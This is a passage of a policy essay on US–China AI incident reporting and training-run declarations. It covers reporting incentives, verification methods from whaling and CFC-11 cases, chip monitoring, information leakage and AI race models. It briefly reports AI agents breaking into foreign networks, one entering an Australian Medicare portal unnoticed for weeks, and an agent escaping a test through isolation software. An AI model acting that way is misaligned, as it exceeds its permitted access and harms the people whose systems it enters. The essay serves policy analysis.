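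Ge measured isolation by how differently a country and the United States voted at the United Nations. After the reform, each additional unit of distance was associated with about 8% more outbreak reports in the simplest analysis and about 38% more with the fullest set of controls. Countries politically distant from China or Russia showed no comparable increase. WHO itself publishes these reports, so a rise could reflect its new powers more than governments' honesty, but the result held when Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation.

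Other studies give similar but less detailed evidence. *Concealing Disease* found that delays in governments' reporting of outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 were caused by unwillingness to report as well as poor detection. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found shorter delays in countries with stronger civil liberties, though it used development data from a single year. A free press makes concealment harder, which again raises q.

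Incentives can also determine whether a government looks for problems at all. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) argue that the threat of trade and travel sanctions discourages countries from searching for outbreaks. A government that expects to be penalized for every AI incident it reports has a similar reason to avoid asking its companies too many questions. Local news of an incident may also fail to reach the national government. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists from the region described political and bureaucratic obstacles to passing news up from the local level.

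For Washington and Beijing, the most worrying of these findings is Ge's that countries imposed stricter COVID-19 travel bans on those they were politically at odds with, while economic ties and distance made little difference. Rivals should therefore expect harsher penalties for reporting than friends do.

### Lowering the cost for AI incidents

Checks by the other side can raise q, the chance of discovery, and the two governments can also reduce r by agreeing on how they will treat a notice. In the first example, the government concealed an incident when q was 0.2. If an agreement cut r from 5 to 2, that government would report the incident, because 1 + 2 is greater than 2.

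L would probably fall too, because a government caught hiding an incident can face the same sanctions as one that reports it, plus a penalty for hiding it. If L fell from 10 to 7, the left side would be 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4, which is still enough to justify reporting. The agreement should protect only governments that report their own incidents, so that the penalty for concealment remains.

The receiving government would agree not to treat the first notice of an accident as an admission of fault or hostile intent, and to wait for a follow-up report before publicly assigning responsibility. The sender could then include facts it is unsure about without preparing a defence. This protection should lapse if the sender knew the notice was false. It also should not cover the AI developer, which would have less reason to fix its systems if it escaped all consequences. Neither government can promise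 that legislators, courts or the press will stay silent, so the sender would still face some blame.

China and the United States could agree not to cite the notices they send each other as grounds for export controls, trade penalties or bans on companies, while remaining free to act on evidence from elsewhere. Without such an agreement, a Chinese official might fear that the United States would use a notice about a dangerous new model to justify tighter chip controls, and an American official might fear that China would use one to ban a US company's products.

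A promise not to impose sanctions in response to an incident notice is only partly enforceable. New sanctions are usually public, so a government can see whether they follow its notice, but it cannot easily prove that the notice prompted them. If China had sent a notice the week before November's new US limits on remote access to chips, officials in Beijing might have blamed the notice even if the Commerce Department had planned the limits for months.

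The agreement would also need an exception for self-defence. If an American agent were spreading through Chinese hospital networks, China would have to be able to block it at once. To prevent a repeat of the Omicron bans, such measures could apply only to the system involved and expire after, say, 30 days unless the government gave technical reasons for extending them.

A government has more reason to report an accident if it gets help in return. African countries, for example, reported more meningitis when a report brought vaccine. After an AI incident, the government that receives the report could share technical traces of the attacker, ask its own companies to close accounts the attacker was using, or search for a stolen model on servers in its territory. It should offer most of this help only in response to a report, as the vaccine programme did. Neither side is likely to let the other's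 engineers into a damaged system, and some kinds of help would reveal how a government monitors networks. The simplest help is a prompt reply that the receiver does not regard the event as an attack.

The table applies the inequality to three kinds of incident, with L fixed at 10 for simplicity. The other numbers are again invented.

| Incident | Terms of the exchange | h | q | h + qL | r | Result |
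|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into a government network abroad | No protections | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | Report |
| Criminals steal a model at home | No protections | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | Conceal |
| Criminals steal a model at home | No blame, no sanctions, help in return | 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | Report |
| Near miss inside a company | No protections | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | Conceal |
| Near miss inside a company | No blame, no sanctions, help in return | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2 | Conceal |

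A break-in abroad is the easiest to report, because the victim may discover it and could mistake it for an attack. The protections make the most difference for a theft at home, which the rival might otherwise never hear about. They are not enough for a near miss, where discovery is unlikely and the other government has little to offer. The governments could lower r further by discussing near misses at their regular meetings without naming the company or the date, since engineers can learn from a fault without knowing whose it was.

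## How the other side can check what it is told

Even if two governments agree not to punish honest reports, the one receiving a report must still decide whether to believe it. States have often reported on their own activities under treaties, and some of those reports were badly wrong. The Soviet Union sent false whaling figures for decades, and nobody exposed them until 45 years after the first. Factories in eastern China made a banned gas that nobody reported, and scientists published the evidence about six years after emissions began to rise.

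### Soviet whale catches

A 1946 convention required whaling countries to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. The Soviet Union signed it and began falsifying its reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third. In the Antarctic, they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. The cause was mainly domestic, since the state set high production targets and paid crews that met them bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary.

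The false data also misled the International Whaling Commission, the body that set catch limits. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres. This encouraged whalers to hunt females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

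Other whaling nations suspected cheating by the 1950s. In the early 1960s, three scientists working for the Commission noticed that catches per unit of effort were declining in every country's data except the Soviet Union's, and ignored most of the Soviet figures. In 1965, the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that known catches could not explain how many humpbacks were dying, as Clapham and Ivashchenko recount in *A Whale of a Deception*. He also cited two numbered metal tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks but that Soviet fleets reported finding in a sperm whale and a fin whale.

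The Commission did not pursue his evidence. Its members had no procedure for reporting each other's violations, and Norwegian whalers and officials did not raise their suspicions at its meetings because they feared the Soviet Union would leave. In 1954 Norway had proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's support, helped delay this until 1972. Soviet ships then carried Japanese observers, and some falsification continued with the observers' knowledge while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

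Soviet scientists exposed the false catch reports. The fleets had kept a second, secret set of logs with the real catches, and biologists on board had seen the whales being killed. One of them, Yuri Mikhalev, complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. In December 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the fraud at a conference in Texas. He and several former whaling biologists then recovered the true figures.

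### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, must report how much CFC-11 they produce. According to their reports, production had ended by the start of 2010. The amount in the air should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly, according to the *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

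*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) made the increase public. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists can calculate emissions from these measurements because they know roughly how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. According to NOAA's later figures, emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018, and each figure has an uncertainty of 10,000 tonnes.

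Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using wind data and measurements of polluted air from two stations in eastern Asia (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). The region accounted for 40% to 60% or more of the global increase, mostly from the provinces of Hebei and Shandong, according to *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* by EIA, an environmental campaign group. EIA had investigated in China the year before and found widespread illegal use of the gas by foam makers.

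Exposure quickly reduced emissions from eastern China, from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to about 5,000 by 2019, when the global total was back to its earlier level. The measurements do not show whether the Chinese government knew of the production. If the factories hid it from the government, China's reports were wrong but not dishonest.

### Why one took decades and the other a few years

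CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could measure it far from the factories without asking China's permission. They also knew how quickly the gas should have been disappearing, so they could spot the excess. By contrast, Soviet crews butchered whales on factory ships, leaving almost nothing for outsiders to measure, and the Soviet state controlled the logs of the true catches.

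Politics also explains part of the difference. The whaling commission had evidence of cheating by the mid-1960s and did nothing with it, while the scientists who measured CFC-11 published their results and treaty members responded. The air monitoring stations do not cover every region well, so nobody has identified where the rest of the extra emissions came from. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists involved, said the treaty's members were expanding the measurements as a direct result, according to the University of Bristol.

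A large training run shares features with both cases. The building and its power supply are visible from outside, but the record of what the chips computed stays with the operator.

### Satellite images and power

Analysts can estimate a large data centre's maximum electricity use from satellite images of its cooling equipment and electrical substations, and from planning documents that give its expected power supply. Independent researchers already publish such estimates for the largest AI data centres, and a government can make its own without the other side's consent.

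A site's power supply limits how much it can compute. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so a 140-megawatt site could power about 100,000 of them. Running all year at 40% of top speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer chips that do twice as much work per watt would double that total, so the analyst also needs to know which chips the site uses.

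A rival can therefore reject a declaration that is too large for the declared site, but it cannot confirm one that fits. In a year, the site in the example could complete one enormous training run, complete ten runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP each, or answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that power readings alone would rarely distinguish these uses if a state wanted to hide a run, though temporary access to the code would help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

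Public estimates have the same limit. Outsiders can estimate the power of the largest sites, but no one appears to have published an estimate of the computation used to train any closed frontier model of 2026 (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Developers of these models rarely publish the figures that either method of calculating it requires. An intelligence agency may know more, but it cannot easily show its evidence to other countries without exposing its sources.

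### Chip counts

Counting chips can reveal computing power that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread training over many smaller sites and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A count starts from manufacturers' sales records, customs data or an inspection. It gives a country's total computing power, which limits how many large training runs the country could do in a year.

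American companies design many of the leading chips and need licences to export the most powerful ones to China, so US officials can see the legal trade. Beijing has no comparable record of the chips in American data centres. US export records still omit smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies make at home, so a count based on them would give only a minimum for China's total. It also would not show what the chips were being used for.

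Measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a coded message from a server could also help to verify the chip's location. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out Shanghai, which is more than twice as far. The method needs new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones. It also depends on a secret key inside the hardware, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Current chips probably need better protection before rival governments can rely on this method.

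### Records kept by the hardware

To check a declared training run directly, a verifier needs to know what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, describe security features that would make chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis. These traces could give the most complete view of how a site uses its chips. Some versions of the features are already common because they protect against hackers.

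Getting both governments to trust the records is harder. Chinese officials would have to accept records from chips that American companies designed, and American officials would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the chips in Chinese buildings. Older chips without adequate security might need to be replaced.

Separate devices would reduce the need to trust the chips. A network tap copies data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Other sensors measure physical quantities such as power. If a site's declared jobs should have used 85 units of energy in a month but the sensors recorded 100, the verifier can ask what used the other 15. This comparison works only if engineers can predict how much power an efficient version of each job would need, and Baker and colleagues list that prediction among the unsolved problems.

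Operators could attach some taps and sensors to existing chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. A year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still had to be designed or found. They expect that a determined state could get around both built-in and external monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

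### Re-running samples of declared training

A verifier can randomly choose some of the checkpoints a developer saved during training and repeat the training from each one with the same data and code. If the result closely matches the next checkpoint, that part of the declaration is probably true.

The sample can be small if much of the record is false. Suppose checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 20 of them. If a tenth of the intervals are false, the chance of catching at least one is

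1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 equal intervals and a verification centre repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If one interval in a hundred was reported falsely, the centre has only about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Repeating 20 intervals takes 2% of the original computation. For a 35-day run on 100,000 chips, a centre with 2,000 similar chips would need another 35 days.

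That centre would hold parts of the model, its code and its training data, which are among the things a rival would most like to steal. Both governments would have to trust its security, which Scher and Thiergart consider very difficult. Researchers also need better ways to recognise data or code prepared to pass a partial re-run. A perfect match in the re-run would still not rule out another, undeclared run.

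The two governments could use a related technique to check the results of safety tests. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a protected area that hides its data from the machine's owner. The governments could approve the test program in advance, run it there and see only the score. They would also need proof that the tested model was the one the developer later released. Simple versions are close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

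### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspection is the most practical option that requires consent. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave, much as arms inspectors count missiles at declared bases. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, since it requires no new technology. But a count would not show what the chips computed, and inspectors cannot count chips at sites they don't know about.

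With regular access, inspectors could also help a government show that a site is not training large models. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train one model together. The inspectors would not have to see any code. This arrangement suits a data centre that only serves customers, but an operator would be very unlikely to accept it at a site it also uses for training.

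People who work on a training run may know things that cameras cannot record. Baker and colleagues propose interviews by inspectors and confidential programmes through which staff could report violations. Both methods are relatively simple, have precedents, and cover hidden sites, which technical monitoring of declared sites does not. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

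Soviet whaling shows how weak whistleblowing can be as a check when whistleblowers have no protection. Many people on the ships knew about the fraud, and some scientists complained, but only to the government that had ordered it, because they had nowhere else to go. A whistleblower programme would have to give staff a safe way to reach somebody outside their government. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept that readily, because both would see it as an invitation to spy.

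### What incidents leave behind

An AI incident may involve a single agent for a few minutes, so satellite images and chip counts are of little use. The evidence is in the records of the computers the agent used or entered.

A victim's logs can show when a connection arrived, where it came from and which files it opened. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, for example, uncovered the name of an OpenAI server. A government can examine its own agencies' logs without asking anyone abroad, but somebody has to look at them while they still exist. The Australian government did not notice the June intrusion into its Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to it 83 days later. If the portal had kept its logs for only 60 days, investigators would have had no record to check against the company's account.

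AI developers and cloud companies hold another part of the evidence, platform records that can show which account started an agent and what instructions it received. These records could establish whether an attack began as a company's test or a customer's crime, but a foreign government usually can't see them without the cooperation of the company or the company's home government. For an openly released model, there may be no platform records.

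Security firms work for victims in several countries and may recognise the same method in different places. They can confirm parts of a notice independently of the government that sent it. However, they see only their clients' systems, and Chinese and American officials may distrust findings from each other's firms.

A rival would probably learn of some incidents without a notice:

- an agent disrupts a public service in the rival's country;
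- an agent breaks into a foreign network, and the victim detects it;
- a widely used AI product fails in both countries at once;
- criminals use the same model to attack organisations in many countries.

The other side would probably not detect a model theft that the developer keeps quiet, an AI agent's escape that engineers stop before it leaves the company, or a fault in a secret military system. No network of outside stations measures such events the way air-sampling sites measure CFC-11, so only intelligence agencies might find out about them.

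A break-in that the foreign victim has missed falls between these groups. A notice is particularly useful here because the receiver can check it against its own records. But the receiver should be careful about inferring from an accurate notice that the sender is honest about everything else. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific reported all 401 killer whales they caught, but only 11 of about 681 right whales, a protected species. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* found false figures for eight of the twelve species they hunted, including figures inflated to hide illegal catches. A government could likewise report minor break-ins honestly and conceal the theft of a model.

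### What a rival can check now

The table sorts typical statements by how far the receiver could check them with present methods.

| Statement | Can the receiver check it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre is at this site and has about this much power | Yes, without the sender's help | Satellite images and planning documents |
| The site is large enough for the declared run | Roughly, without the sender's help | Estimates of power and chip type |
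| Our agent entered your network on this date | Often, without the sender's help | The victim's logs, if they still exist |
| The site contains this many chips | Yes, with consent | A count by inspectors |
| Thieves copied this model from one of our companies | Partly, with consent | The developer's records |
| This training run took this many FLOP | Only with consent, and the methods are not ready | Hardware records and re-run samples |
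| We carried out no other large training runs | No | A nearly complete account of the country's chips would be necessary |
| We have told you about every incident | No | Whistleblowers or intelligence might reveal an exception |
| We did not intend the incident | No | Test records can support the claim but not prove it |

The two governments could begin with facts that each can check without the other's help. If each declared the location and power of its largest data centres, the other could compare the list with its own satellite images within weeks. It could then ask about any missing site before either side had disclosed anything about a model. The governments could also check later declarations of training runs against these lists, since each run would have to fit the capacity of a site they both already knew about.

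The governments should also agree on a procedure for questioning a declaration, with a deadline for the answer. Members of the whaling commission noticed that the Soviet Union was adding factory ships while catch limits were falling, but they did not officially discuss it. With such a procedure, a government that saw a large new data centre but received no declaration of training runs there could ask what the site was for without first accusing the other side of cheating.

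## What a report gives away to a rival

Details make a report easier to check, but a rival can use many of them for other purposes. Suppose Washington tells Beijing exactly when an American AI agent entered a Chinese ministry's network and which software flaw it used. Chinese investigators can then find the traces in their logs, but Chinese intelligence officers can also try the flaw on American networks that run the same software.

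### What a rival could learn

An incident notice can expose a weakness. If an agent escapes from a test through a flaw in software that many American companies use to isolate their experiments, a foreign hacker who reads the notice can use the same flaw to break into any company that hasn't yet fixed it. A notice can also reveal a capability. If an agent finds a new flaw in power-grid software without human help, the receiving government learns that American models can do this and may ask its own developers to match it.

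Less obviously, a report can reveal how well a developer monitors its systems. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal on 19 June, and the company had logged the access by 12 August. A foreign intelligence service could infer from those dates that OpenAI might take weeks to notice what its agents were doing, and that a spy who took control of one might have as long before being detected.

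A training-run declaration reveals scale, timing and location. Scale may be the most sensitive item for China. If Beijing declared a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over five weeks, American officials could calculate that the developer had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100 chips. If US export records showed far fewer, the rest must have been smuggled, rented abroad or made in China, and Washington would know how well its export controls were working. A thief could learn from the end date when the finished model will be on the developer's servers. A named location gives a saboteur a target, although satellites already show where the largest data centres are.

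*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes similar risks in joint safety research. Such research might advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider common procedures, including a shared definition of an AI incident, relatively safe to work on because the parties mostly write down what both already know. Filling in an incident form is riskier than designing it, because a real notice contains information the rival doesn't already have.

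A report gives away only information that the rival would not have learned anyway. After Hugging Face announced the July attack and OpenAI admitted its role, an official notice repeating those facts would have given away almost nothing.

### Openness and security in arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of revealing too much to a rival has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants assurance that it won't. Monitoring has to reveal enough to give the inspecting state a good chance of catching a violation, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the agreement.

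If the inspecting state needs at least a 60% chance of detecting secret arming, but the inspected state feels safe only with inspections that give a 40% chance or less, no agreement is possible. If better procedures raise the safe limit to 70%, any level between 60% and 70% will work. If the inspecting state's satellites already give it a 60% chance, it doesn't need inspections. In the published model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

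Their main example of failure is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office responsible for both protecting Saddam Hussein and hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

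A state may also want to hide that it is weak. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem by limiting large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

The United States and the Soviet Union reduced the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

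### Whether the trade-off applies to AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested the idea on 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses. They asked how easily an observer can tell these uses apart, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, states need intrusive inspections, which expose many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Arms control failed for almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons, and they expect AI to belong there too.

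That finding concerns limits on weapons. A voluntary exchange of reports requires less openness than a treaty that bans large runs. A government that has promised to stay below a limit has to convince its rival that it isn't cheating, whereas a government that only wants early warning can benefit from a declaration even if it suspects that the other side has omitted some runs.

The danger to the sender may be greater than in missile inspections, because an inspector cannot take a missile home, but a visitor who copies a model's weights leaves with the whole model. A short declaration contains no weights, but checking it can bring outsiders close to them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that technologies that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, so they do not always make agreements easier.

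The same visit could also harm one country more than the other. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports much of what an inspector would see. That describes many American data centres, though some also do military work. The Chinese government conceals more about its economy and armed forces, so it has more to lose from a visit.

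Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage how others use AI instead of limiting what they possess. Incident notices fit this approach because they concern an event and its effects. The drawback is that a government can respond only after something has gone wrong. Training-run declarations concern a country's future capabilities, so they are much closer to the dead zone.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

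Openness could also change how carefully each side develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

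A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, the team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose that enmity is 1 and both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with any level below 0.3, and it would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the other team could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. The chance of disaster is then 80%. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

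If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it expects to be behind, and a strong team is more careful. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Setting | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

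Sharing information about capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the more hostile setting and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the less hostile one. In both settings, the risk is lowest when neither side knows anything about capabilities, including its own, but this isn't a real option because governments already know how many chips their companies own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement to slow down would need.

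Their model leaves no room for luck, because the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. If one state's score is higher by d, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

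Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when capabilities are publicly known than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close are tempted to cut safety. When luck matters a great deal, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so even close rivals remain careful.

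The space race illustrates the danger of openness between close rivals. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite programme he had let fall behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

Secrecy had bad effects in the missile race of the same years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on the belief that the country was far behind. But better information did not end the build-up. By 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

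In models from 2026, competitors can change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause when their AI is only somewhat more capable than current safety measures can handle, but race if it is far beyond that point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A firm that cannot see whether its competitor has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself.

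### What the models imply for notices and declarations

The United States and China may be in the situation where openness about progress is most dangerous. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said that America has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect states to regard a race as decisive if they foresee rapid progress, as many AI developers do. A declaration showing that a Chinese company was about to catch up could therefore push American developers to shorten their safety tests.

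The argument against declarations is weaker in practice than in the theoretical models. Companies announce most of their strongest AI systems on release, so an advance declaration often reveals a system only weeks or months early. In the theoretical models, each side also knows the range within which its rival's capability must lie. A real government may guess far too high, as the US Air Force did, and declarations seem most useful in that case because an honest one would calm it. They seem most dangerous when they reveal that the race is closer than the receiver expected.

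Incident notices contain less information about who is ahead, and in the models each side has a reason to want the other to avoid accidents. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because its rival's carelessness can undo its efforts. If both contribute equally and enmity is at its maximum, safety can fall by half when neither knows its own capability. A notice that helps a rival fix a dangerous fault therefore also protects the sender.

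Incidents that reveal a surprising ability are an exception. A notice that an agent had taken control of a power grid by itself might frighten the receiver into a race, much as Sputnik frightened the United States into the space race. The sender could describe the effects and the remedy without explaining how the agent succeeded.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA. The country that leads in a technology has more secrets worth copying. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit,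 US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that favoured slowing AI development but described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world.

If the accusation is true, American officials have good reason to keep technical details out of their notices. The accusation is a weaker reason to send no notices at all, because distillation requires many answers from a model and a one-page notice contains none. A country that leads in a technology can also benefit from making its rival safer. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

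The help can also go the other way. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the July attack on Hugging Face.

The Chinese objection is that disclosure may help the United States hold China back. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A list of China's largest training runs would show American officials which companies to sanction and how many chips each one had.

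Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual reporting of safety incidents, but says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

The two governments can partly meet this objection by writing the forms together and requiring the same entries from both sides. Washington's rival could still give away more, because Washington could compare a declared total with its export records. A promise not to base sanctions on what the other side reports would also be harder to enforce for declarations than for incident notices, because American officials could quietly use a chip estimate when they next revised export controls.

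Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US did the opposite in November when it limited remote access to chips. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that the two countries need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities to set up an incident mechanism, without first building strategic trust. This answers the objection better for incidents, where the two countries may face a common criminal threat, than for training runs.

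### Safety in parallel

The two countries could also exchange very little and each work on safety at home. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expects each government to reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. He would keep a limited exchange on new threats and on ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, and Chinese officials with regulating AI.

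Sheehan's test for sharing information is whether it improves safety much more than capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where technical talks are too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

Sheehan's approach does not require trusting the other side's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, American officials can ask detailed questions to judge whether the Chinese side understands it and has worked on safeguards. Good answers are some evidence of what China may do, but not a guarantee. Sheehan opposes trading safety measures for looser export controls because he thinks a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. He also accepts that his approach may not be enough.

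Safety in parallel gives away much less than regular declarations of training runs, and it could continue even if neither side ever declared a run. It is a reasonable substitute for those declarations while relations are poor. It works best alongside notices of cross-border incidents, because a foreign hospital cannot learn from another country's domestic testing, however good, that an escaped agent is in its network.

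### Ranges, delays and third parties

Industry analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that how long the incident channel lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. The simplest way to protect an exact figure is to report a range instead. If the top of the range for a five-week run rises from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the receiver's highest estimate of the number of chips used rises from 250,000 H100s to about 830,000. The wider range hides more, but it is of little use for judging whether the declared site is large enough.

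Fixed bands are safer than ranges that the sender chooses each time, because a rival may be able to guess the exact figure from a narrow or oddly placed range. Incident reports could, for example, give the number of affected systems as 1 to 10, 11 to 1,000 or more than 1,000. But the address of a computer that is still attacking someone has to be exact, or the victim cannot block it.

Delay protects information that will soon lose its value. A government that declares a training run three months after it ends does not help a thief plan for the completion date, but the receiver also loses time to prepare. Delay works better for the part of an incident notice that explains the underlying flaw. The sender can immediately describe the effects and how to block the agent, then explain the flaw once companies have repaired it. If the repair takes a month, the receiver has to protect itself for that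 month without fully understanding the cause.

Each government could give its exact figures to a third-party agency, which would confirm only that the declared ranges were correct. Coe and Vaynman think this avoids the trade-off in principle, provided that both sides trust the agency to be impartial and to keep secrets. Iraq had reason to doubt that UN inspectors would keep its secrets, since the United States reportedly infiltrated their work there.

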